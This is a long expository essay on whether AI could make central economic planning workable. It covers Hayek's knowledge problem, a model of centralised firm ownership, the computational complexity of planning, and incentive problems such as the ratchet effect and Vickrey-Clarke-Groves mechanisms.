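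Boettke and colleagues extend the argument about tacit knowledge from skills to noticing problems. Somebody doing a jigsaw can't describe the missing piece exactly but recognises it on sight, and they think entrepreneurs recognise unmet needs similarly. They conclude that a planner's computer can't use tacit knowledge, "since it is by definition inarticulate".

This doesn't follow, because machine learning works from examples, such as films of the baker's hands, the temperature of the dough, and a record of which loaves people bought, so she doesn't have to explain anything. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite systems that match people at recognising images, and others that pick up the habits of skilled workers from transcripts and eye-tracking. Nobody had to put that knowledge into words, and the engineers who trained the systems mostly couldn't have. But the skill does have to leave some trace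 that a sensor can record.

A better argument from Boettke and colleagues is that a million shopkeepers looking for problems will notice more than one planning office does, however expert its staff. And if the planner gets powerful AI, the shopkeepers might get it too. This is a strong argument against a human ministry, but a weaker one against a superintelligence that could run a copy of itself in every shop, because just as many would be looking for problems. The copies would also tell each other what they found, which rival firms often don't. But copies of one system are much more likely than a million different shopkeepers to all overlook the same thing.

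Rare situations are another difficulty. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe a "long tail" of cases with little or no data, and give medicine as a field where the rare cases matter most. People have often learned better than machines from a few examples. A superintelligence by definition would not have that weakness, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig more or less concede this about the powerful AI they have in mind. But a superintelligence still couldn't learn from a customer's odd remark if nothing recorded it.

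### Who should own the cafés?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn the dispute into a model of a firm. In the simplest case, the firm has a headquarters and two managers, who each run a café. All three can make efforts that no contract can specify in advance, such as getting to know the neighbourhood's tastes. They compare what happens when headquarters owns both cafés and when each manager owns her own.

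Ownership matters because it affects how much of the reward for her effort a manager can expect to keep. The model divides the proceeds among the two managers and headquarters by a rule called the Shapley value. The three can join the group in six possible orders, and each one's share is the average, over those orders, of what their joining adds to what the group can produce. The model also assumes that a manager can produce something alone or with headquarters, but with the other manager only if headquarters is there too.

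The result then depends mostly on two numbers. Both are measured relative to the value of a little extra effort by a manager who works with headquarters and one café, which is set to 1. The coordination gain, λ, is the value of the same effort when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is its value when she runs her café alone, and lies between 0 and 1.

If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager has nothing to run until headquarters arrives. She arrives second, straight after headquarters, in one order out of six, which contributes λ/6 to her reward for extra effort. If she owns her café, the same order contributes only 1/6. But she also arrives before headquarters in half of the orders, and each time she can at least run her own café, which contributes α/2. (When she arrives last, the whole group is present, so it makes no difference who owns what.) Central ownership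 therefore gives her a stronger reason to make an effort if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to make an effort when it owns the cafés. Nobody in this model keeps the full benefit of their effort, so everyone does too little. An arrangement that makes all three do more is therefore better. If α is 0.2, central ownership is certain to be better once λ exceeds 1.6.

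All this assumes that headquarters can acquire the managers' knowledge. If the knowledge stays in a manager's head, headquarters can own her café but can't run it without her. The coordination gain then disappears from her bargaining with headquarters, and in the model it is better for managers to own their cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as Hayek's case and argue that AI changes the answer by making the knowledge transferable.

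AI also raises the number of cafés that headquarters can keep track of, K. With N managers, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, the threshold falls quickly as K rises.

| Cafés that headquarters can handle | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

If headquarters can handle only two of the ten cafés, central ownership is better when coordination multiplies the value of effort more than sixfold. If it can handle all ten, a gain of about a quarter is enough. Central ownership may also be better below these thresholds, for instance when headquarters' efforts matter much more than the managers'.

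The formula mostly depends on what fraction of the businesses the planner can handle. A planner that could handle a thousand businesses out of a million would need λ to exceed about 1,200. So the result doesn't support planning a whole economy unless the planner can handle nearly all of its businesses.

### What the model leaves out

The ban on deals between managers matters most, because it removes the market. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig defend a central hub partly by counting links. Ten managers who each deal with all the others need 90 links, counting each direction separately, while a hub needs only ten. But the users of tin in Hayek's example coordinated by watching one price, without any links to each other.

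Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't work out what happens if the two managers can deal directly with each other, but the calculation is short. Let β be the value, on the same scale as before, of a little extra effort by one manager when the two work together without headquarters. The threshold that λ must exceed becomes 1 + 2α + β. If working together adds nothing, β equals α, and the threshold is 1 + 3α again. If the managers can coordinate their cafés as well as headquarters could, β equals λ, and λ would have to exceed 1 + 2α + λ, which is impossible. In that case no coordination gain, however large, would guarantee that central ownership is better, though it still could be, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

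The model also takes the value of the cafés' output as given. That is reasonable for a real chain, since customers pay for the coffee and the chain buys its beans at a market price. A planner in charge of everything has no outside market from which to learn what the coffee is worth. Boettke and colleagues make a similar point about the size of firms. To decide whether to open another café or leave the street to somebody else, a chain has to compare the costs of organising the work inside the firm with the costs of trading outside it, and they see no way to do that without money prices.

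In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, his published comment on the model, Avi Goldfarb has "quibbles" about using it to draw conclusions about Hayek and socialism, though he says political economy isn't his field. His main objection is that knowledge may flow the other way, from the centre outwards. The headquarters of a café chain often has the harder skills, such as marketing and managing supplies, while much of the work in the cafés follows a manual. An AI that could pass on what headquarters knows might let a café owner leave the franchise. He adds that AI may let one person do the work of a department, and cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it on an innovation task. He also expects the technology to spread widely, as personal computers did.

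Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that knowledge could flow outwards, but they think the centre keeps its advantage when the cafés depend heavily on each other. That is correct within the model. However, Goldfarb is in effect predicting that AI will raise α, because a café owner with good AI can do more alone. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold with two managers rises from 1.6 to 3.4. AI would raise both K and α, and we can't tell from the model which effect is larger.

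Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list other forces against centralisation. Signals take time to travel, so a machine that must react within milliseconds, or that is on Mars, has to decide for itself. Even AI agents can't write contracts that cover every contingency, so some agents may need the right to decide what happens when something unforeseen comes up. And people may want a human judge to pass sentence, or may pass competition and privacy laws that keep power and data dispersed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy. That is plausible for the technical ones, but a more capable AI doesn't make competition or privacy laws any less binding.

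### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Neither the baker nor her customers know whether people will buy her seaweed rye loaf. According to Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023), Hayek's side of the debate holds that firms don't know their costs until they produce, that shoppers don't know what they will choose until they see the choices, and that nobody knows which inventions will work. No sensor can collect this knowledge in advance, because nobody has it yet. Gmeiner and Harper report that about 40% of new consumer products fail, and that only half of the American firms founded in 2012 survived five years, even though their founders had a strong incentive to predict well.

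Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, rest their case against AI planning on this point. Lange had written that a computer could solve the planner's equations "in less than a second". Boettke and Candela call the modern version of this claim old wine in an "irrelevant new bottle". They argue that assuming perfect knowledge and an unchanging world assumes the problem away. They think the real task is to find which of the technically possible ways of making things are worth what they cost, and that only market competition can do this.

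Dapprich and Greenwood reply that mathematical planning does this kind of sorting. In the city with 100 tonnes of steel and 150 days of work, suppose a workshop thinks of a new oven that takes one tonne of steel and two days. At the shadow prices, those resources could otherwise have produced only 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8 of an oven, so the new design is worth adopting. A design that takes 1.5 tonnes and 2.5 days would use up enough for 1.1 ovens, so it isn't. The workshop can work this out from the two shadow prices, without knowing who else wants the steel. Dapprich and Greenwood conclude that shadow prices could be "aids to the mind" just as market prices are.

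This is a good answer to the objection as Boettke and Candela state it, but it doesn't explain who would think of the new oven or why they would bother. Dapprich and Greenwood admit that the planning models include little about incentives, and that existing ones represent whole sectors rather than individual firms.

They also propose a way to find out what consumers want. People would spend tokens in shops, and the planner would adjust each token price until shoppers bought all the stock. If apples then sold for more than they cost to produce, the planner would have more of them grown. Boettke and colleagues attack an earlier version, which measured costs in hours of labour, arguing that a good's price would match its labour cost only by coincidence. But the planner is meant to bring the two together by changing how much is produced, and Dapprich's version uses shadow prices, which also take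 account of scarce resources such as steel.

Another objection by Boettke and colleagues, that past prices are a poor guide to demand for new products, is harder to answer. What people paid for landlines, for example, would have been little help in predicting how much they would want a smartphone. Dapprich and Greenwood suggest that machine learning could forecast demand, but they don't claim that the forecasts would be perfect, and demand is hardest to forecast for products with no sales history.

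A preprint, *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, applies the discovery argument to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots. It argues that their economic knowledge is "derivative" because they learned it from records of economies that markets had coordinated. The preprint holds that only competitive bidding reveals what people would give up to get one thing rather than another, so the records would stop showing this if a planner abolished markets. The Mises Institute makes a related argument in *Why Smarter Computers Won’t Make Socialism More Workable*, which says that planners might manage for a while with information left over from a previous market economy, but that it would soon go out of date.

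Both are fair warnings against putting a present-day chatbot in charge of an economy that no longer has markets. They are less persuasive against a planner that keeps shops open, because people who spend tokens on apples give up pears, and sales data reflect that trade-off. The preprint also analyses 127 firms built around AI and finds that dependence on a model provider and frequent changes of direction help to predict which firms survive. That is evidence about start-ups competing in a market, and has little to do with whether a planner could replace the market.

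Optimists have a bolder hope that AI might simulate competition without running it, which Cosmos Institute lists among the claims it sets out to rebut. A superintelligence that knew people very well might predict that the seaweed loaf would fail and save the baker the trouble of making it. It would surely do better than the 40% failure rate. But it would need to check its predictions, particularly for things unlike anything people had tried, and the only way to do that is to bake some of the loaves and offer them for sale.

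So a planner would have to experiment, which doesn't require private ownership. It could set aside flour for strange recipes, run a thousand trials at once and compare the results more carefully than any market does. Stopping the failures is harder. In a market, a baker whose bread nobody wants runs out of money, whether or not any official admits the mistake. Boettke and colleagues think this quick, clear feedback is the great virtue of markets, and that nobody has shown how a central plan could reproduce it. A planner could close the bakery, but it would be judging its own experiment by its own objective.

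Gmeiner and Harper doubt that a planner would let people experiment. A good planning system looks for departures from the plan, and entrepreneurs depart from it. If the system stops an entrepreneur, the city loses her invention. If it leaves small businesses alone but takes them over when they grow, people have less reason to start one. This is a problem for a planner that tries to control everything, but one that values new ideas could leave some of the economy unplanned. Gmeiner and Harper say China did this by letting firms sell in free markets once they had met their state targets.

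Their broader test for an AI planner is whether its results are indistinguishable from those of an unplanned economy. They concede that AI "seriously undermines" the arguments of Mises and Hayek, but say it couldn't find the "highest and best use" of resources without market prices. By this they mean whatever use the people who value a resource most will pay for at market prices. A planner that gave medicine to the sickest patients rather than the highest bidders would fail this test even if it knew everything. The argument therefore shows only that a planned allocation would differ from the market's, not that it would be worse.

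Sandbu's critics, such as Boettke and Giguère, also rely on the idea that the knowledge doesn't exist in advance. But the past is a good guide for flour, lorries and existing kinds of bread, and the predictions Sandbu hopes for might well be enough to keep the city fed. They would be much less reliable for things nobody has made yet. A city can miss out on a new kind of bread and still be well organised, but to know that its allocation was optimal, the planner would have to compare it with things nobody had thought of trying. The argument from discovery is therefore much stronger against a claim to have found the best society than against a claim to run a decent one.

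### If the planner did have the knowledge

A reply to Acemoglu published by the University at Buffalo raises a problem that Hayek didn't have to consider. If AI agents trade throughout the economy, an AI planner must predict the behaviour of agents that are also predicting each other. The reply concludes that this makes planning impossible, which seems too strong, since anybody who trades in a market full of AI agents faces the same problem and gets by with rough guesses. A planner that had replaced the other agents with parts of itself would face the problem only when dealing with foreign countries.

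Acemoglu thinks "AI socialism" offers only a superficial critique of Hayek. He calls it "a very big if" whether AI could do all the computing and data collection that markets do now, but his main objection would apply even if it could. In the early 1930s, a famine killed five million Ukrainians. Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information to calculate the right allocation, but used it to take as much grain from the region as possible.

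Better sensors would only have helped Stalin find more of the grain. A planner that knows where all the food is may still not want everyone to eat, so solving the knowledge problem isn't enough for a well-organised society, let alone an optimal one. The example doesn't show that an AI planner would behave as Stalin did.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Acemoglu still doubts human-level AI is close and thinks current models fail where human judgement is most valuable. His argument about power doesn't depend on his being right about this, and it becomes more pressing as AI becomes more capable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are far more optimistic about what AI can do, but they share his worry about power. They expect that owners of very large, centralised firms would have more influence over laws and over what the public reads, and that people whose skills no longer earned much might invest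 less in education, which could weaken democracy in the long run. Gmeiner and Harper think that under an AI planner much of the power would pass to the programmers. Elected officials would still take the blame for the plan, but they would have to rely on the programmers to explain it.

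## Theory: can the plan be computed?

In the 1930s, Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board should find prices by trial and error. In 1967 he wrote that the board could now solve its equations on an electronic computer, and he called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age". Critics like to quote that remark, but in the same essay Lange accepted that some economies might have too many goods, or equations too awkward, for any computer to handle, and that planners would then have to rely on the market.

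Even if the planner had all the knowledge that Hayek thought it could never get, it would still have to work out a plan before the plan went out of date.

### Adding up what a plan needs

In the simplest planning problem, a planner starts with a list of what people should end up with and works out how much of everything the economy has to produce. This takes some work because industries use each other's products. Suppose a power station burns half a tonne of coal for each megawatt-hour of electricity, the mine uses 0.2 megawatt-hours for each tonne of coal, and households want 90 megawatt-hours.

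Making 90 megawatt-hours takes 45 tonnes of coal. Mining that coal takes 9 megawatt-hours, so the power station has to make 99. That takes 49.5 tonnes, which take 9.9 megawatt-hours to mine, so the power station has to make 99.9. The next round gives 99.99, and the plan settles at 100 megawatt-hours and 50 tonnes.

The economist Wassily Leontief wrote this problem for a whole economy as

x = Ax + d.

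x lists how much of each good the economy produces, and d lists how much of each people want to end up with. A gives the amount of each good that goes into one unit of every other good, so Ax is what the industries use up themselves. We can solve the equation by starting with x = d, putting it into the right-hand side to get a better x, and repeating. The values of x settle down if the industries make more than they use up. If mining a tonne of coal took more electricity than the coal could generate, each round would add more than the one before, and no plan would work.

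Almost every entry in A is zero, since a loaf takes flour and electricity but no shampoo. Mathematicians call such a table sparse, and a computer can skip the zeros. The statistician Cosma Shalizi quotes an estimate that the Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983 (*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, 2012). The textbook method for solving equations exactly is Gaussian elimination, which uses one equation to remove an unknown from all the others. It takes about (2/3)n³ steps for n equations if it doesn't skip the zeros. With 12 million products, a computer that does a billion steps a second would need over 36,000 years. If each product has 100 direct ingredients and 20 rounds are enough, repeated substitution takes the same computer less than a minute.

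This is why Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, could claim that the computers of their day were fast enough to compute a national plan, given a careful choice of algorithm. They wanted to plan in units of labour time, and the same rounds of substitution can add up all the labour that goes into a loaf.

*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) proposes a plan that a computer recalculates every night. It reports from simulations that planning for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods would be trivial for ordinary hardware. Factories would report how their needs change with their output, so the recipes would not have to stay fixed. Samothrakis wants only to supply necessities outside the market, not to replace it.

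The objection that there are too many equations is therefore wrong for this problem. But somebody still has to write the list d, and Leontief's table allows only one recipe per product.

### Choosing what to make

A planner can use linear programming to choose the products and the recipes. Suppose a town has 100 hours of labour and 150 hours of machine time. A unit of bread is worth 3 and takes one hour of labour and two of machine time. A unit of cloth is worth 2 and takes one hour of each.

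| Plan | Labour hours | Machine hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 bread | 75 | 150 | 225 |
| 100 cloth | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 50 bread and 50 cloth | 100 | 150 | 250 |

No plan can be worth more than 250. Pricing every hour of labour or machine time at 1 shows why. Bread takes three hours and is worth 3, and cloth takes two hours and is worth 2, so no plan is worth more than the hours it uses, and the town has only 250 hours.

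Those prices are also the shadow prices. With one more hour of labour, the town could make 49 bread and 52 cloth, worth 251. With one more hour of machine time, it could make 51 bread and 49 cloth, also worth 251.

A superintelligent planner could use the same method to prove to a sceptic that its plan was the best one, and checking the proof would take far less work than finding the plan. But the proof assumes the values 3 and 2. If cloth were worth only 1, the best plan would be to make 75 bread and no cloth, and a quarter of the labour would be unused.

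The method cannot supply these values. Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who first developed linear programming, had planners fix the mix of goods in advance and then make as much of that mix as possible. If they want two units of bread for each unit of cloth, the town makes 60 units of bread and 30 of cloth. As Shalizi says, this leaves the problem unsolved, because somebody still has to choose the mix.

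### Ten quintillion years or five minutes

*Central Planning's Computation Problem* (Engelhardt, 2013) gives by far the longest estimate of the computing time. Engelhardt imagined a computer with data on how much wellbeing every person would get from every good. It has to divide a fixed stock of 80,000 kinds of consumer goods among six billion people to maximise total wellbeing, with no production. Multiplying goods by people gives 480 trillion equations. Engelhardt calculated that the world's 500 fastest supercomputers would need 10.5 quintillion years to solve them, while the universe is about 14 billion years old. Boboc repeats this figure in his reply to Sandbu without mentioning that others have disputed it.

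The figure assumes Gaussian elimination. Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, points out that this method doesn't even fit the problem, because it could give somebody a negative number of shoes. His own method starts by giving everyone an equal share of each good. It then works out how much each person would gain from a little more, moves the good from people who would gain less than average to people who would gain more, and repeats. (The same principle gave Ana eight of the ten units and Ben two under the adding-up rule.)

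In Cottrell's tests, three or four rounds were enough, and a desktop computer shared out 10,000 goods among 10,000 people in about a minute. The time grew in proportion to the number of goods and the number of people. He therefore estimated that one supercomputer could do the same for Engelhardt's whole world in about five minutes.

Cwik and Engelhardt (2023), in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, concede that the original method was inefficient, but they object that Cottrell made the problem easier by leaving out interactions between goods. A baseball bat, for example, is worth more to somebody who has a ball. If every good can affect the value of every other, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of goods. They say the 2013 supercomputers would then need eight minutes for the original numbers of goods and consumers, but this is an arithmetic error, and their own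 assumptions give nearly six days. They then raise the number of goods to 373 million, roughly the number Amazon sells, and the number of consumers to 8.2 billion, which would take even a much faster modern supercomputer 108,529 years.

The estimate of 108,529 years rests on the unrealistic assumption that every product interacts with every other. Bats go with balls, but owning a bat makes almost no difference to which shampoo you want. If each product interacts with only 100 others, the computation takes about eleven days. If the computer also considers only 10,000 products for each person, since nobody is a plausible customer for all 373 million, it takes less than half a minute. The 100 and the 10,000 are guesses, and somebody would have to find out which products matter to whom, but they are far more realistic than assuming that every product matters to everyone.

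Better methods have helped much more here than better hardware could. Engelhardt cites a physical limit that would let computers become about 10 billion times faster than most of today's. Even at that speed, his original calculation would take a billion years. Changing the method, without changing the machines, cut it to days. A superintelligence ought to be good at finding better methods.

Neither side wants a planner to do this calculation. Cottrell notes that almost all socialist theorists would leave consumer goods to some kind of market, and that no market maximises total wellbeing either.

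### A thousand years for one plan

Shalizi's objection is more serious because he includes production and assumes a good method. The fastest linear programming methods he knew of are guaranteed to finish in a number of steps that grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities to choose. In 2012, commercial software could handle about 12 million quantities in a few minutes, and he generously assumed it took one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With 1,000 places, n is 1,000 times larger and the calculation takes about 30 billion times as long, or roughly a thousand years.

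Some of Shalizi's critics replied that Cockshott had already shown that central planning is computable. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi answered that Cockshott's method only adds up the inputs for a plan that somebody has already chosen. He is right, because the calculation with coal and electricity did not determine whether the town should build a wind farm instead.

But computing the plan could take much less than a thousand years, because the n^3.5 guarantee covers the hardest problems of a given size, and real ones can be much easier. *Very Large-Scale Linear Programming* describes an older airline crew-scheduling problem with 12,753,313 variables. The method used there broke the problem into a series of small ones, and the solution time grew little as the number of variables rose.

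Shalizi doubts that a national economy splits up so neatly, since every industry draws on the same limited supply of labour. A planner could still avoid solving everything at once by finding a shadow price for labour through trial and error, much as Lange's board would, and letting each region solve its own problem at that price. How well this works depends on how many things the regions share. Shalizi adds that finding a good way to divide up the economy is itself a hard computing problem, and that each region's computer would then look rather like a firm.

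Accepting a plan slightly worse than the best one saves very little time, because the n^3.5 guarantee already allows for a small error. The planner might instead stop at the first plan whose value passes some threshold. Shalizi suspects that this is no easier, because a planner that could find such a plan quickly could keep raising the threshold until it reached the best plan.

His argument shows that meeting a threshold close to the best plan must be hard if finding the best plan is hard, but not that meeting a modest threshold is. A city that already feeds itself starts with a good enough plan, and its planner can look for improvements. The thousand years are therefore a much stronger objection to computing an optimal society than to running a well-organised one.

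### Projects that come whole

Linear programming also assumes that a plan can include half of anything, but half a bridge is useless. Suppose a planner has ten tonnes of steel. A crane takes six tonnes and is worth 9, while each of two boats takes five tonnes and is worth 7. The crane gives the most value per tonne, but building it leaves only four tonnes, too little for a boat. The best plan is to build both boats, which are worth 14. No price of steel would lead shipyards and crane-makers to this plan, because at any price low enough to make the boats worth building, the crane is worth building too.

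With three projects, the planner can check all eight combinations, but each extra project doubles the number. A computer that checks a billion billion combinations a second could check every combination of 50 projects in about a thousandth of a second, but 100 projects would take about 40,000 years. Good software rules out most combinations without checking them, and many real problems of this kind are manageable. But nobody knows a method that is fast for all of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists, in which case a superintelligence won't find one either.

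Economies of scale cause similar trouble. Shalizi's example is a regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs fuel, pilots and runways however few people are on board. A planner that tries only small changes will never find it worthwhile to fly the first passenger, although a full plane might be well worth flying. The planner therefore has to compare very different plans, and the simple proof that worked for bread and cloth no longer applies.

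Planning for many periods also makes the problem bigger. Steel that goes into a new mill this year can't go into ovens, but the mill makes more ovens possible later. So the plan has to treat steel in each year as a separate good. By Shalizi's formula, doubling the number of periods makes the calculation take about eleven times as long.

Uncertainty can be worse than that. If each year's harvest can be good or bad, there are 1,024 possible histories over ten years and more than a billion over thirty. A 2007 message in a mailing-list thread called *A startling quotation from Engels* discusses linear programmes with a billion variables. The basic problems had at most a few million variables, and most of the increase came from covering thousands of possible futures to find a plan that would work in as many of them as possible. A planner can save time by sampling possible futures, but may then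 miss a rare disaster.

Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* accepts that a calculation is not worth doing if the answer comes too late to act on. When a storm closes the port, a rough plan that evening is more useful than a perfect one next month. Cottrell and Cockshott suggest that neural networks might help. They compare the task to that of a butterfly, whose nervous system balances the energy the insect spends flying against the nectar it finds, without doing any arithmetic.

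This is a fair case for using AI in planning, since a trained system might quickly propose good plans even when nobody can compute the best one. But butterflies survive by finding enough nectar, so their survival is no evidence that they find the most.

### Markets have to compute too

A market is in equilibrium when people want to buy exactly what is for sale at current prices. Shalizi reports that, with the methods we have, computing the best prices is as hard as computing the best plan. A planner that only sets prices, like Lange's board or Parson's "Price Max", therefore faces an equally hard computation.

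How hard it is to compute equilibrium prices depends on what people want. Fast methods exist for some simple preferences. For others, such as wanting goods in fixed proportions, computer scientists have proved that the problem is among the hardest in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but every known method for finding one can take impossibly long when the problem is large.

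These results apply to markets too. In a market, people and firms look at prices and change their offers, and a computer with the same information could imitate them step by step. If no computer could find the equilibrium in a reasonable time, the market couldn't either. Millions of people thinking at once speed up the search, but not by enough if the number of steps grows exponentially. So critics of planning can't use these results to argue that markets reach an ideal outcome that planners could never compute.

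Lange made a related complaint that real markets may never settle. When pork is expensive, farmers raise more pigs. By the time they sell the pigs, there is too much pork and the price collapses, so they raise fewer, and the price shoots up again. In the 1930s he had assumed that prices set by the planning board he proposed would settle.

Trade between pairs of people avoids some of the difficulty. Shalizi describes Rob Axtell's result that such trade gets close to an equilibrium in time that grows only as n², faster than any known central method. However, the final allocation depends on who happens to trade with whom first. Trading in pairs may be a good way to use up the gains from trade, but it gives no reason to think the result is the best of the efficient allocations.

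*The Incompleteness of Central Planning* makes a stronger claim against planners, based on limits to what any algorithm can compute, however long it runs. Shalizi had argued that the difficulties are "about scale, not principle". He is clearly right about a finite linear programme like the one for bread and cloth, since a computer with enough time will solve it.

### Can an economy outgrow its planner?

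AI would also change the economy that the planner has to manage. If AI systems invent products and write contracts much faster than people do, the economy might grow more complex as fast as its planner improves. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* observes that growth in computing creates more data as well as more power to process it. Boboc adds that new goods appear every day, so a plan for one moment soon goes out of date. Cwik and Engelhardt describe a race between new products, which make the planning problem larger, and better computers and algorithms, which make it smaller.

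Boboc overstates the difficulty of computing a plan by counting pairs of goods. A million goods make almost 500 billion pairs, but one price for each good is enough to determine every exchange rate between them. Shops, for example, don't have to list the price of bread in shoes. A planner can likewise use shadow prices instead of working out an exchange rate for every pair.

How quickly the computing time rises with the number of goods matters more. The table shows how long a plan would take if the planner's computers became 100 times faster, with today's time set to 1.

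| Number of goods | If time grows as n | If time grows as n² | If time grows as n^3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rises 10 times | 0.1 | 1 | 32 |
| Rises 100 times | 1 | 100 | 100,000 |

If the number of goods rises as fast as computing power, a planner whose method takes time proportional to the number of goods just keeps up, and a planner with a slower method falls behind. So the argument could be right, but only if the number of goods rises rapidly and the planner uses a slower method.

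A crude historical test is to compare the growth in the number of products with the growth in computing power. Amazon's 373 million products in 2023 are about 31 times the Soviet Union's 12 million in 1983. The two lists count different things, but if we take the increase at face value, the n^3.5 formula implies a calculation about 170,000 times longer. Over the same forty years, the fastest computers became roughly a billion times faster, which more than makes up for the longer calculation.

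People designed most of those products, and AI might design them much faster. But a million new designs for shoes would still use the same leather and machines. A planner could allocate leather and machine time to the shoemakers and leave the designs to them. Plans based on broad categories can, however, be badly wrong about particular goods, a complaint Kantorovich made about Leontief's tables.

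The argument is stronger if the planner has to predict independent AI agents, a problem raised in the University at Buffalo's reply to Acemoglu. A planner with 1% of the economy's computing power can't simulate the other 99% in full, and faster computers won't change this if everybody gets them. The planner might need such a simulation to find the best possible plan, but without one it could still keep a city supplied by holding spare stock and correcting mistakes as they show up.

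## Theory: would people tell a planner the truth?

Even a planner that can solve any equation needs numbers to put into it, and many of those numbers come from people who gain or lose by the answer. Supporters of planning accept this. Cockshott and Cottrell wanted rules that make it "in people's interest to supply accurate information", as quoted in a passage by Boettke and Candela that P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism* reproduces.

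Suppose a workshop needs 100 tonnes of steel, and the planner gives every workshop what it asks for. Running out would stop the work, while spare steel costs the workshop nothing, so it asks for 150. The planner notices that people exaggerate and cuts every request by a third. The first workshop now gets the 100 tonnes it needs, but a workshop that honestly asked for 100 gets 67, and next year it will ask for 150 too.

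### The ratchet effect

People who have to meet a target have the opposite reason to lie. Imagine a baker whose target is 100 crates of bread this year, though she could make 120. She earns one token for each crate above the target, and each crate beyond the first 100 takes effort worth half a token to her. Next year's target is whatever she made this year, and the planner sacks anybody who misses a target. The table shows her gain in tokens after subtracting the effort.

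| What happens | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She makes 100 every year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She makes 120 every year and the target rises | 10 | –10 | –10 | –10 |
| She makes 120 every year and the target stays at 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

So she makes 100 and hides that she could make more, at least until the year she retires. Soviet managers were familiar with this problem, which economists call the ratchet effect because good results push the target up and it doesn't come back down.

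The planner could promise to leave the target at 100, but once it has seen the 120 crates it will be tempted to break the promise, and the baker knows that. An AI planner might be easier to believe than a ministry. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI agents may be able to read each other's source code and act on what they find, which would allow commitments that people can't make. If the baker's own AI could check that the planner's code never raises a target, she could safely bake 120, provided she also trusted whoever can rewrite the code.

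Keeping the promise also means paying the baker 20 tokens a year for extra work that costs her only 10. The planner could pay less if it knew her costs, but she has no reason to reveal them. Economists call the extra 10 tokens an information rent, and a planner that relies on what people tell it usually has to pay some.

### Rules that make honesty pay

From the 1960s the economist Leonid Hurwicz studied how to design mechanisms, the rules that turn people's reports or bids into an allocation and payments. He called a mechanism incentive-compatible if people do best by telling the truth. In 1972 he proved that when there are few traders, no mechanism can always reach an efficient allocation, leave nobody worse off than before they traded, and make honesty everybody's best policy. Markets therefore share the planner's problem, since a big enough buyer in an ordinary market can gain by pretending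 to want less.

Suppose a planner has one machine, which is worth 10 to a workshop called Ash, 7 to Birch and 4 to Cedar. If the planner gives the machine to whoever claims to value it most, each workshop can exaggerate without limit. If the winner has to pay its own bid, Ash will bid just over what it guesses Birch will bid, and if that guess is too low, the machine goes to a workshop that values it less. William Vickrey's 1961 solution is to give the machine to the highest bidder and charge it the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, Ash gets the machine, pays 7 and gains 3. The table shows what Birch would gain or lose by lying while the others are honest.

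| Birch's claim | Who gets the machine | Price | Birch's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ash | 5 | 0 |
| 7 (the truth) | Ash | 7 | 0 |
| 9 | Ash | 9 | 0 |
| 11 | Birch | 10 | –3 |

Ash can't gain by lying either. Any bid above 7 wins the machine at the same price, and any bid below 7 loses it. A workshop's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so no workshop has to guess what the others will bid.

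Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea in the 1970s to almost any collective decision, and economists call the result the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. The planner chooses the option with the highest total reported value, and each participant pays the amount that everyone else loses because of their presence. Without Ash, the machine would have gone to Birch, who values it at 7, so Ash pays 7.

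One problem with this mechanism is that the payments don't balance the planner's budget. Suppose the three workshops could share a crane that costs 12, and it is worth 10 to Ash, 7 to Birch and 4 to Cedar. The planner should build it, because its total value of 21 exceeds its cost. Without Ash, the crane would be worth only 11 and the planner wouldn't build it, so Ash pays the missing 1. Birch and Cedar pay nothing, because the planner would build the crane without either of them. The planner therefore collects only 1 of the 12 it needs. In the auction, the planner had 7 left over, but it couldn't simply share that out among the workshops. If each got a third of the price back, Birch could raise its refund by bidding 9.

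Collusion is a worse problem. If Ash and Birch both claim that the crane is worth 12 to them, neither claim is needed to justify buying it, so nobody pays anything. They could do this even if the crane were worth only 1 to each of them, and the planner would then spend 12 on something worth 6.

Nobody can bid money they don't have, either. If Cedar makes artificial limbs and has 4 in the bank, it can't bid more than 4, however much the machine would help its customers. The mechanism then maximises something closer to willingness to pay than to wellbeing, like the calculation that put the smelly factory in the poor district.

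Finally, the planner has to find the best allocation, then repeat the search with each participant left out in turn. If it finds only a roughly good allocation, participants may be able to gain by lying. This matters for a whole economy, where the best plan may be impossible to compute in time.

### What no mechanism can do

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite studied rules that pick one option from everybody's rankings, without using payments or chance. They independently proved in the 1970s that if such a rule could pick any of at least three options, and people might rank them in any order, then either one person always gets their way or somebody can sometimes gain by lying. The voter who moved candidate B from second place to last under the Borda count was exploiting such an opportunity.

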